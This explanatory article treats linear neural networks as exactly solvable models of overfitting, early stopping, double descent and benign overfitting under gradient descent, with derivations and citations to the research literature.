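# Linear neural networks as solvable models of overfitting

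## Linear networks, overfitting and the tools used to solve them

A linear neural network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the product to the next layer. The output is therefore a linear function of the input, however many layers there are, so the network can represent only the functions that ordinary linear regression can. Theorists study linear networks for how they train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. A linear network trained this way fits noise, predicts worst when it has about as many weights as examples, and, if it has several layers, can alternate between long plateaus and sudden improvement. Nonlinear networks behave similarly, but theorists can often write a linear network's error at every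 moment of training as a formula.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares linear networks to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system whose full solution shows which mechanisms to look for in systems that have no full solution. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that theorists should learn all they can from linear models with several layers before they study the role of nonlinear activations. Researchers still debate how much the linear solutions explain about practical networks.

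### Training error, test error and overtraining

In supervised learning, a network receives P examples, each an input x with a label y, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output ŷ close to the label. The training error is the average of (y − ŷ)² over the P examples. The test error is the same average over new examples from the same source. A network overfits when it fits accidental features of its training set, especially noise in the labels, which increases its test error. Overtraining is overfitting that develops during training, when the training error keeps falling while the test error reaches a minimum and then rises.

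A linear network with a single weight can overfit. Suppose the network is ŷ = wx and the true rule is y = x. Two training examples both have x = 1, but noise has changed their labels to 1.3 and 1.1, so the training error is lowest at w = 1.2. Gradient descent from w = 0 passes w = 1, where the test error is lowest, on its way to 1.2. After that, each step lowers the training error but raises the test error. If the noise had instead lowered the labels to 0.9 and 0.7, the weight would have stopped at 0.8 and the test error would have fallen throughout training. Averaged over the two cases, the test error reaches its minimum shortly before training ends.

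The harm comes from training repeatedly on the same two labels. If each step were small and used a new example, the noise would average out and w would settle near 1. Advani and Saxe (2017) make this argument in general form in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. The gradient from a new example is an unbiased sample of the gradient of the test error, so training on a stream of new examples moves the weights downhill on the test error on average, and overtraining cannot happen. Training on a fixed set follows the gradient of the training error, which has its minimum at different weights. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after one or a few examples, so it may look like training on a stream. In practice it usually makes many passes, or epochs, through one dataset, so Advani and Saxe count it as training on a fixed set.

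*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression trained with K epochs of stochastic gradient descent, and derives the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for a single pass to reach the same test error. For small K the factor is about K, so a repeated example is nearly as useful as a new one. For larger K the factor levels off at a value that rises with the size of the dataset (logarithmically, when the error surface curves upwards in every direction). *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports a nonlinear case of heavy repetition, in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Over 100 epochs, overfitting broke the usual power law between error and computation. The power law returned when the training included altered copies of the examples (data augmentation), which had the same effect as fresh data.

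### The same function, a different error surface

A shallow linear network has one layer of weights. With N inputs and one output it computes y = wx, where w is a row of N weights. A deep linear network has two or more layers and computes

y = W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1 x.

Multiplying the weight matrices of a deep linear network together gives a shallow network with the same output for every input. A deep linear network can also represent every linear map, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, reported that people often thought linear units uninteresting for this reason. They then showed that the error has saddle points as a function of the separate weights, which can't be seen from the product of the matrices alone.

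The smallest deep linear network has two weights and computes y = abx. Suppose the true rule is y = sx with s positive, the labels have no noise and the inputs have mean square 1. A model with a single weight w has the mean squared error (s − w)², a parabola with one minimum. The two-weight network has the error (s − ab)², which is zero along the whole curve ab = s. This surface is not convex, because on a convex surface the error at a midpoint is never higher than the average of the errors at the two ends. For s = 1, the error is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them.

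The motion across the surface is easiest to follow under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, in which the weights change continuously. For the single weight,

τ dw/dt = s − w,

and for the pair,

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The variable t is training time, and τ is a time constant inversely proportional to the step size. The first equation is linear. In the other two, each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so small weights grow slowly and large ones grow fast. At the origin both rates are zero and training stops, but almost any small change to the weights starts them moving towards the curve of solutions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, noted that a² − b² stays constant during training, which confines each run to one hyperbola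 in the plane of a and b. The starting weights therefore determine which of the infinitely many solutions the run ends in.

If the two weights start equal, with a small product u₀, the equations have the solution

ab = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)),

an S-shaped curve, whereas the single weight starting from zero follows w = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), which rises at once and then slows. Take s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001. At time τ the single weight has covered 63% of the distance and the product less than 1%. The product reaches the halfway mark only at about 3.5τ, and then needs little more than another τ to reach 90%. A start a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the wait, to 6.9τ. So a network that computes nothing but straight lines can show a plateau followed by a sudden gain, and the plateau comes entirely from the multiplication of weights.

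Deep linear networks also have no poor local minima to trap training, even though their error surface is non-convex. Baldi and Hornik proved this for networks with one hidden layer, where the minimum is unique up to trivial rescalings and mixings of the hidden units. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved for any depth and widths that every local minimum of the squared error is a global one and every other point of zero slope is a saddle. Depth makes some of the saddles flatter. With two weights, the surface curves downwards from the origin in one direction, but with three, y = abcx, the slope and curvature both vanish there, and gradient descent from a nearby point takes even longer to escape.

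### A teacher with noise

To say how well a network generalises, one has to know the rule behind the data. Most of the solved cases therefore use a teacher, a known rule that labels the examples, and a student, the network that trains on them. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in the journal version of the 2017 preprint, use the linear teacher

y = w̄x + ε.

The N teacher weights w̄ are random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w², and the label noise ε has variance σ_ε². The ratio σ_w²/σ_ε² is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At an SNR of 5, the value used in many of the paper's plots, the noise variance is a fifth of the variance of a teacher weight. Each input component is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1/N, so the expected squared length of an input vector is one for any N.

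With these choices the test error of a student with weights w has a simple form:

test error = |w̄ − w|²/N + σ_ε².

The first term is the student's distance from the teacher. The second is the lowest possible test error, since no student can predict the noise on a new label. A student with all weights at zero has an average test error of σ_w² + σ_ε².

The data ratio α = P/N, the number of examples per trainable weight, also matters. When α is below 1, the student has more weights than examples and can fit every label exactly, including the noise, but it generally cannot when α is above 1. Theorists usually let P and N grow without limit while keeping α fixed. In that limit, differences between random datasets average out, so the formula for the mean error also describes a single run.

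### Directions in the data

Write the P inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the P labels as a row y. Gradient flow for the shallow student is then

τ dw/dt = yXᵀ − wXXᵀ.

This is a set of N equations coupled by the matrix XXᵀ, and they become independent when the weights are expressed along the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of XXᵀ is a direction in input space that the matrix only stretches, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Here λ equals the sum of the squared components of the P inputs along that direction, so it is large when the examples vary a lot along the direction and small when they hardly cover it. The student's weight along each eigenvector approaches its final value exponentially with a time constant τ/λ, so the weights settle first along the directions with the most data.

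If λ = 0 for a direction, no example has a component along it, so the weight along it never changes. These directions make up the frozen subspace. For example, suppose a student with two weights is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and label 2. Every weight vector whose entries add up to 2 fits this example. Gradient descent can move the weights only along (1, 1), so it ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0). If it starts from (3, −3), it ends at (4, −2), which also fits the example but keeps all of the initial weight along (1, −1).

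Of all the weight vectors that fit this example, (1, 1) is the shortest. In general, a shallow linear network trained by gradient descent from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector among those with the lowest training error. This solution is w = yXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, an inverse that leaves the directions with λ = 0 at zero. Gradient descent finds the shortest vector because it starts at zero and each step is a weighted sum of the inputs, not because the training error penalizes large weights.

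When a network has several outputs, the useful directions come in pairs. The matrix yXᵀ now has one row per output, and its entries measure how strongly each output correlates with each input. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by a singular value s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the modes, a network with one hidden layer splits into separate copies of the two-weight network above, one per mode, each with its own s.

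### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Since the eigenvalues of XXᵀ set the speed of learning in every direction, a theory of the shallow student needs to know how they spread. For random inputs a theorem that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967 gives the answer. When the input components are independent with variance 1/N, and P and N are large, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the interval between

λ₋ = (√α − 1)² and λ₊ = (√α + 1)²

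with the density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ).

If α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero, because P examples span at most P of the N directions.

| α | Share of exact zeros | Range of the other eigenvalues | Where their density peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one half | 0.086 to 2.91 | 0.17 |
| 1 | none | 0 to 4 | grows without limit towards 0 |
| 2 | none | 0.17 to 5.83 | 0.33 |

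At α = 1/2, the distribution has a spike at zero, then a gap, then a lopsided hump that rises steeply and trails off to the right. At α = 2, the spike is gone and the hump has the same shape, stretched to twice the width. In both cases, the examples give reasonably good coverage of every direction they reach.

At α = 1 the gap closes. The density near zero grows like 1/√λ, and about 6% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.01. In the other two cases, the only eigenvalues below 0.01 are the exact zeros. N random examples are just enough to span N directions, and by chance they vary very little along some of them. Unlike in the frozen directions, the student does learn along these, but slowly and from very little signal, and it needs large weights to fit any noise in the labels.

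Researchers began using this spectrum in the theory of learning around 1990. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, used it to derive the training time of a single linear unit, which diverges at α = 1. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used it to track the test error during training. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), they added noise to the teacher's labels and found that the test error begins to rise after a finite time.

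The law also works for networks of moderate size and for inputs that aren't Gaussian. Le Cun and colleagues tested it on simulated data with only 200 input dimensions, where each component was randomly +1 or −1. The eigenvalue histograms at α = 0.6 and α = 4 agreed well with the predicted curves. (They divide XXᵀ by the number of examples, so their edges are smaller by a factor α.) It matters more that the inputs are independent and have zero mean. A non-zero mean adds one isolated eigenvalue of order N, far above the rest, which greatly slows training because gradient descent has to take small steps. They warned that correlations between the inputs might produce a quite different spectrum.

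## A single-layer network learning from noisy examples

A shallow linear student learns along each eigenvector of XXᵀ at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue λ. Predicting the test error also requires knowing the distance between student and teacher along each eigenvector throughout training. Advani and Saxe solved for this distance exactly, including the effect of noise, and averaged the result over the Marchenko-Pastur distribution to get the test error as a function of training time.

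### One direction at a time

For the whole training set, the teacher's rule is y = w̄X + ε, where ε is now a row of P noise values. Substituting it into the gradient-flow equation τ dw/dt = yXᵀ − wXXᵀ gives

τ dw/dt = (w̄ − w)XXᵀ + εXᵀ.

The term (w̄ − w)XXᵀ moves the student towards the teacher. The term εXᵀ adds error to this update, because a finite set of noise values always correlates a little with the inputs by chance.

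Take a unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, and let z and z̄ be the components of w and w̄ along it. The component of the noise term along v is εXᵀv. Its variance is σ_ε² times the squared length of Xᵀv, which is vᵀXXᵀv = λ. So it equals √λ ε̃, where ε̃ is a random number with the same variance as the label noise, and the student's weight along v obeys

τ dz/dt = λ(z̄ − z) + √λ ε̃.

The weight comes to rest at z̄ + ε̃/√λ instead of z̄, and on the way there

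z̄ − z = (z̄ − z(0)) e^(−λt/τ) − (ε̃/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ)).

The test error depends on the square of this difference. The teacher's weights, the initial weights and the noise are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish on averaging. Dividing by the teacher variance σ_w² leaves the error of one mode:

mode error = (1 + INR) e^(−2λt/τ) + (1 − e^(−λt/τ))² / (λ·SNR).

INR, the initialisation noise ratio, is the variance of the initial weights divided by σ_w². The term (1 + INR)e^(−2λt/τ) is the error from not yet having learned the rule, and it decays to zero as the student learns the teacher's weight. The term (1 − e^(−λt/τ))²/(λ·SNR) is the error from fitting noise, and it grows from zero to 1/(λ·SNR). The test error, in units of σ_w², is the average of the mode error over all N directions plus the constant 1/SNR for the noise on the new label.

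If the labels contain any noise, the mode error is a parabola in e^(−λt/τ) with its lowest point strictly between 0 and 1, so the average error along every direction with λ > 0 first falls and then rises. Baldi and Chauvin had already studied the error on held-out examples in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, using a related model with as many outputs as inputs. They found that the error curve depends critically on the initial weights and the noise, and that under simple assumptions it has a single minimum if the initial weights are small enough.

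### Why slow directions do the most harm

Suppose the SNR is 5 and the student starts from zero weights. Every mode then starts with an error of 1, but what happens next depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Mode error at t = 5τ | At t = 100τ | After unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

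The error along the mode with λ = 1 falls to 0.17 and then settles at 0.2, so overtraining raises it only slightly. The error along the mode with λ = 0.01 reaches its minimum, 0.95, at about 5τ, when the student has learned only 5% of the teacher's weight along that mode. By 10τ the error is back at 1, the same as for a student that has learned nothing along the mode, and it then climbs to 20.

The harm comes from the size of the weights. When λ is 0.01, the training inputs hardly vary along the direction, so the student needs a weight ten times as large as at λ = 1 to fit the same amount of label noise. New inputs vary as much along this direction as along any other, so the large weight produces large errors on them. When λ is below 1/SNR, here 0.2, the error from fitted noise ends above the starting error of 1, so a student with zero initial weights would, on average, do better along that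 direction without any training than after training to the end.

The student also learns these directions last, because the fitted noise along each one builds up over a time of about τ/λ. Early stopping therefore works by ending training after the student has gained most of what it can from the well-covered directions but before it has fitted much of the noise along the poorly covered ones.

### Frozen directions and the gap above them

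A mode with λ = 0 has an error of 1 + INR at all times. The student learns neither the rule nor the noise along that direction. These directions form a frozen subspace, which is easy to miss when looking at individual weights because typically all of them change during training.

When α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the directions are frozen, and they permanently add (1 − α)(1 + INR) to the test error. Because this contribution grows with INR, large initial weights greatly increase the test error when data are scarce. But the frozen directions cannot cause overtraining, because their error never rises.

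Overtraining therefore depends on the non-zero eigenvalues, and above all on the gap between zero and the smallest of them. At α = 1/2 the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.086, so with an SNR of 5 the fitted noise along any direction can't exceed 2.3. At α = 2 the smallest is 0.17, and the limit at the same SNR is 1.2. At α = 1 there is no gap, so the fitted noise has no upper limit.

The gap also widens when the student grows and the dataset stays fixed. With ten weights per example (α = 0.1), the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.47 and the ceiling falls to 0.43. Advani and Saxe attribute the small amount of overtraining in very large networks to the frozen subspace and this widening gap. The student is still inaccurate in this model, because at α = 0.1 nine tenths of the teacher's weights lie in frozen directions and the student never learns them.

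A gap can come from the model as well as from the data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, applied the mode-by-mode method to kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarity of a new input to each training input. In their synthetic task, a fixed fraction of the labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part of the similarity function adds nearly the same constant b to every eigenvalue. After rescaling, the student's fit to the rule along a mode is

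λ/(λ + b) · (1 − e^(−(λ+b)t/τ)).

Even the slowest mode finishes in a time of about τ/b, and the factor λ/(λ + b) keeps its weight small. If b is small, the test error still falls and then rises. If b is large, the test error falls until the end of training, but the student underestimates the rule. At one intermediate value of b, the fully trained student classifies new inputs better than any kernel in the family does at any stopping time, even though it has fitted every random label. So noisy labels alone do not make early stopping necessary. A shallow linear network corresponds to b = 0, where b neither speeds up the slow directions nor reduces their weight.

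### Three amounts of data

Averaging the mode error over the Marchenko-Pastur distribution gives the test error for any data ratio. With an SNR of 5 and zero initial weights, the test error starts at 1.2 (in units of σ_w²) and then develops as follows:

| α | Lowest test error | Reached at | At t = 100τ | At t = 1,000τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.83 | about 3τ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.57 | about 3τ | 1.5 | 4.3 |
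| 2 | 0.35 | about 2.5τ | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At α = 1/2 and α = 2, training far too long raises the test error by about a tenth. At α = 1, the student is worse than an untrained one after roughly 60τ, and its error keeps growing. At its best point in training, however, it has a much lower test error than the student with half as much data. The extra examples therefore contain useful information about the teacher, but long training destroys the benefit.

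The growth at α = 1 follows from the shape of the spectrum near zero. At time t, the student is fitting noise along directions with λ close to τ/t. The density of eigenvalues grows like 1/√λ as λ approaches zero, so the share of directions below τ/t is proportional to √(τ/t), while the fitted noise along each is proportional to t/τ. The total fitted noise grows like the product of the two, √(t/τ), so doubling it takes about four times as much training time.

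Krogh and Hertz had found the same special point, α = 1, in 1990 for a noiseless teacher. Except at that point, the student approached its final performance exponentially, with a relaxation time proportional to (1 − √α)⁻², the inverse of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

In a network of finite size the growth at α = 1 does stop eventually, because the smallest eigenvalue is not exactly zero. *Random matrices* (2009) quotes a formula, due to Edelman, for the smallest singular value of a large square Gaussian matrix. With inputs of variance 1/N, it gives the probability that N²λ_min is below x as

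1 − e^(−x/2 − √x).

The median of λ_min is therefore about 0.3/N². For N = 300 this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the test error typically takes about 300,000τ to settle. Training usually stops sooner, so in practice the error at α = 1 depends on when it stops.

To check the theory, Advani and Saxe trained students with N = 300 at all three data ratios. They ran 20 trials with an SNR of 5, zero initial weights, and Gaussian inputs, noise and teacher weights. Test and training error agreed closely with the formulas throughout training. The formulas assume that N and P are infinite, and the simulated data satisfied every other assumption of the theory, so the test shows only that the formulas are accurate with a few hundred dimensions.

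### How long it takes to memorise noise

The same solution gives the training error. Along one mode, the labels have the component √λ z̄ + ε̃ and the student's outputs have the component √λ z. The difference between them, the residual, simply shrinks by the factor e^(−λt/τ). Squaring, averaging and adding up the modes gives

training error / σ_w² = (1/P) Σ [λ(1 + INR) + 1/SNR] e^(−2λt/τ) + floor,

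where the sum runs over the modes with λ > 0. The floor is zero if α is at most 1, since the student can then fit everything. Above α = 1 it is (1 − 1/α)/SNR, the noise that N weights cannot reproduce. At α = 2 half of the noise variance remains, so with an SNR of 5 the training error ends at 0.1 while the test error ends at 0.4.

In the square brackets, λ comes from the rule (when INR is zero) and 1/SNR from the noise. At an SNR of 5, the rule makes up five sixths of what the student has to fit along a mode with λ = 1, but only about 5% along a mode with λ = 0.01. Late in training, then, almost all of the remaining improvement in training error comes from fitting noise. Because the rule contributes more along modes with larger λ, labels from a rule are also quicker to fit than random ones. At α = 1/2 and t = τ, the training error on noiseless labels has fallen to 12% of its initial value,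 compared with 27% for purely random labels with the same variance.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported a related difference in nonlinear networks. It trained them for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and found that easy examples, which fit patterns in the data well, were common in real datasets but not in random ones. The results are only loosely comparable because the linear theory ranks directions, rather than examples, by ease.

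If α is below 1 and training has gone on for long enough, only the slowest mode matters. The training error is then proportional to (λ_min + 1/SNR)e^(−2λ_min t/τ), where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The time to bring it down to a small value proportional to δ is

t ≈ (τ / 2λ_min) log((λ_min + 1/SNR)/δ).

The noise appears only inside the logarithm. At α = 1/2 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a training time of 26τ for noiseless labels, 33τ at an SNR of 5 and 45τ at an SNR of 0.5, so a tenfold increase in noise variance adds about a third to the training time. The amount of data has a far larger effect because it changes λ_min. At an SNR of 5, raising α from 1/2 to 0.9 increases the time from 33τ to about 1,000τ.

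Advani and Saxe suggested that this formula may help explain a surprising experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, an image dataset, with random ones and trained standard networks on it. An Inception network (a convolutional image classifier) reached 100% training accuracy with the same settings as for the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

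The linear formula gives a similar slowdown factor. At α = 1/2, replacing noiseless labels with random ones of the same variance raises the time to reach δ = 0.001 from 26τ to 40τ. But the training curves have different shapes. Zhang and colleagues saw the training error on random labels start to fall late and then drop quickly, whereas in a shallow linear network it falls fastest at the start.

Memorising label noise does not help a network predict new labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained nonlinear networks on images of handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled. They calculated how much information the predictions held about the noisy labels beyond what could be inferred from the true digit. On the training images, this information increased with memorisation, but it stayed near zero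 on held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels.

### Which assumptions matter

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, very small steps and a gradient computed from the full training set. The Gaussian assumption matters least. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives the same mode error, for zero initial weights, with any fixed set of inputs, using only the means and covariances of the noise and the teacher's weights. Gaussian inputs give the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, but so do many other independent inputs.

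Equal variance in all directions matters much more, since the test error equals the squared distance from the teacher only if new inputs vary equally along every direction. Otherwise, as Ali and colleagues showed, each mode's error must be multiplied by the variance of new inputs along that mode. This can make small eigenvalues far less harmful. If λ is 0.01 because all inputs, including new ones, have a hundredth of the usual variance along that direction, the fitted noise of 20 adds only 0.2 to the test error. In the theory of Advani and Saxe, small eigenvalues do so much damage because they arise by chance in the training set, while new inputs have the usual variance along those directions.

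Unequal variances can still produce a separate kind of overtraining. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, studied a linear student with many outputs and a teacher with a single component. In one of their simulations, λ is 1 for half of the directions and 0.01 for the rest. They added the student's weight matrix to its transpose, to make it symmetric, and looked in the resulting spectrum for an eigenvalue that comes from the teacher and is separate from the noise. For a teacher of moderate strength, this eigenvalue appeared once the student had learned the fast directions (λ = 1). It vanished later, when noise ten times larger had built up in the weights along the slow directions (λ = 0.01). When all directions had λ = 1, the eigenvalue never vanished once it had appeared. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) derives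 exact learning curves for Gaussian inputs with more general correlations.

Gradient descent with a finite step size η replaces e^(−λt/τ) with (1 − ηλ)^k after k steps, where t/τ = ηk. Training diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so η has to stay below 0.5 at α = 1. Within that limit, the two expressions are closest, and nearly equal, for the small eigenvalues, which do the most harm. For λ = 0.01 and η = 0.2, they agree to four decimal places after 25 steps.

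Computing the gradient from one example at a time does not prevent overfitting either. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) analysed stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional linear regression, with many passes through a fixed dataset and without assuming small steps. They proved that its test error equals that of gradient flow plus a term that is never negative, and that this term disappears if the learning rate decreases slowly enough to zero. A student that overtrains under gradient flow therefore also overtrains under stochastic gradient descent.

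Paquette and colleagues' proof relies on the error being quadratic in the weights. For problems beyond linear regression, *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) cites experiments in which stochastic gradient descent, at commonly used learning rates, may reach different solutions from gradient flow.

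## The error peak when parameters match examples

At α = 1, the test error of a shallow linear student keeps growing for as long as training lasts. At any other α it settles, and two short formulas give its final value if the student starts from zero weights. As examples are added, this final error can fall at first, then rises without limit as their number approaches the number of weights, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

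### The test error after unlimited training

Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the minimum-norm solution. By then the mode error is 1 along a frozen direction and 1/(λ·SNR) along every other direction. The test error therefore depends on the share of frozen directions and on the sum of 1/λ over the other directions, divided by N. The frozen share is 1 − α below α = 1 and zero above it. Integrating 1/λ over the Marchenko-Pastur density gives the sum:

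α/(1 − α) if α < 1, and 1/(α − 1) if α > 1.

Dividing this by the SNR gives the fitted noise. With a further 1/SNR for the noise on the new label, the test error in units of σ_w² is

(1 − α) + 1/(SNR(1 − α)) for α < 1,

α/(SNR(α − 1)) for α > 1.

At an SNR of 5, a student that always predicts zero has an error of 1.2. The trained student's error is made up as follows:

| α | Unlearned part of the rule | Fitted noise | Noise on the new label | Test error | Squared length of the weights (teacher = 1) |
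|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.2 |

Swapping P and N leaves the fitted noise unchanged, so it is 0.2 at both α = 0.5 and α = 2. The student with more data does better only because it has no frozen directions. Near α = 1, the student's weight vector is much longer than the teacher's.

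The formulas do not require Gaussian inputs. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues proved them in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) for any inputs with independent, identically distributed components whose distribution does not have very heavy tails. The teacher's weights need not be random either. Only the sum of their squares matters, so most of them may be zero.

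### When more data hurts

A student with 1,000 weights at an SNR of 5 has an error of 1.2 with no examples. The error falls to 0.89 at about 550 examples, rises to 2.1 at 900, and returns to 0.89 only at about 1,290. If the only available method were to train to convergence without a penalty on the weights, someone with 900 examples would get a lower error by discarding 350 of them.

Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero shows that, below α = 1, the error is lowest at α = 1 − 1/√SNR, where it equals 2/√SNR. With cleaner labels, the student can use more examples before the error starts to rise. If the SNR is 1 or less, the error rises all the way from α = 0 to α = 1.

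More noise also makes the peak wider. For an SNR above 1, the trained student is worse than one that always predicts zero whenever α lies between 1 − 1/SNR and 1 + 1/SNR. This range is 0.8 to 1.2 at an SNR of 5, and 0.99 to 1.01 at an SNR of 100. In the limit of large P and N, any amount of noise makes the peak infinitely high. Without noise there is no peak, because the error is 1 − α up to α = 1 and zero beyond it, as Krogh and Hertz found in 1990. With noisy labels, well-tuned weight decay removes the peak.

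### A peak over data and a peak over model size

Growing the dataset is different from growing the model, even though the formulas depend on P and N only through their ratio. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes learning curves, which plot the error against the number of examples, from feature curves, which plot it against the number of inputs the model uses. The task stays the same throughout a learning curve, but to plot a feature curve, one has to decide what happens to the teacher when the student grows.

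Suppose the teacher always has as many weights as the student and the variance of its noiseless labels stays fixed. With P fixed and an SNR of 5, the error starts at 0.2 for a very small model, because a few weights are easy to learn from many examples. It then rises without limit as N approaches P, falls to 0.89 at N = 1.8P and climbs slowly towards 1.2. The error falls only once, and the smallest model has the lowest error. Each point on this curve uses a different teacher, so the curve does not compare models on one task.

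Suppose the teacher depends on only a few inputs, and the student receives all of them plus a growing number of irrelevant ones. The formulas still apply, and the best student is again the one with no irrelevant inputs. Just above N = P, however, adding irrelevant inputs lowers the error, from about 2.3 at N = 1.1P to 0.90 at N = 2P. The student can spread the noise over more weights, which makes the whole weight vector shorter. Loog and colleagues recount that Skurichina and Duin reported this effect in 1998, when adding random inputs improved a linear classifier with as many inputs as examples.

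For the error to fall before the peak as well, a larger model must do something better than a small one. In linear regression, this means that the small student lacks some of the inputs the teacher depends on.

### A student that misses part of the rule

Hastie and colleagues analysed this situation with a misspecified model, in which the student sees only N of the teacher's inputs. Let κ be the share of the noiseless labels' variance that comes from the inputs the student sees. If all inputs are independent, the student can't infer the missing ones, so their contribution to the labels is indistinguishable from noise. The effective noise, in units of the noiseless labels' variance, is

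ν = 1/SNR + (1 − κ),

and the test error becomes

κ(1 − α) + ν/(1 − α) for α < 1,

να/(α − 1) for α > 1.

These are the earlier formulas with a weaker rule and stronger noise. A larger student now has two advantages. It captures more of the rule, and the part it misses adds less noise.

The shape of the curve depends on how quickly κ approaches 1. Hastie and colleagues let the missing share shrink as (1 + N/P)^(−q), where a larger exponent q means that the first few inputs carry more of the rule. At an SNR of 5, the formulas give:

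| q | Share of the rule seen at N = P | Lowest error with N < P | Lowest error with N > P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.20, with no inputs at all | 1.12, at N ≈ 5P |
| 2 | 75% | 1.12, at N ≈ 0.2P | 1.02, at N ≈ 2.7P |
| 5 | 97% | 0.64, at N ≈ 0.4P | 0.90, at N ≈ 1.9P |

At q = 2 the curve has the full double descent shape, and its lowest point lies beyond the peak. At q = 5, a small student already has the inputs that carry most of the rule, and its error is lower than that of any student that can fit all the labels. At q = 1 the error rises from the start, because each added input increases the error from fitting noise more than it reduces the error from missing part of the rule. A large model therefore has the lower error when the rule is spread over many inputs, but the advantage at q = 1 and q = 2 is modest, and even the lowest error is far above the noise floor of 0.2.

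The largest possible model is not the best in any of these cases. As N grows, the frozen directions take up nearly all of the input space, and the error returns to 1.2. Hastie and colleagues removed this limit by changing how the inputs relate to the rule. In their latent space model, the labels depend on d hidden variables, and each input is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Each additional input therefore adds another measurement of the same d variables instead of a new, independent piece of the rule.

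With more inputs, the measurement noise averages out. In the version that Hastie and colleagues solved, with N inputs and d hidden variables, the share of the rule's variance that no linear student could predict from the inputs is d/(N + d). With 20 hidden variables, this is 4.8% for 400 inputs and 0.5% for 4,000. They simulated students with 20 hidden variables and 400 examples, averaging over 100 runs. Beyond N = P, the error kept falling as N grew, and the largest model had the lowest error.

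The input variances explain why the frozen directions no longer do much harm. The inputs have variance 1 + N/d along d directions, which contain the whole rule, and variance 1 along all the others. As N grows, the examples cover the d high-variance directions better, while the student's frozen directions are mostly low-variance ones that contain none of the rule.

### Benign overfitting

A student that fits every noisy label can even come close to the best possible test error. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) called this benign overfitting and worked out when it happens for the minimum-norm solution in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

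The mechanism is easiest to see when the inputs have variance 1 along a few strong directions and a small variance δ along each of m weak ones, with m much larger than P. The weak parts of any two examples are then nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about mδ. To fit the noise ε on one label, the student can add ε/(mδ) times the weak part of that example to its weights, which hardly affects its output for the other examples. Over all P examples, these additions have a squared length of about Pσ_ε²/(mδ). New inputs have variance δ along each weak direction, so the additions raise the test error by

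δ · Pσ_ε²/(mδ) = σ_ε² P/m.

With a hundred times more weak directions than examples, the noise stored there costs 1% of σ_ε², whatever the value of δ.

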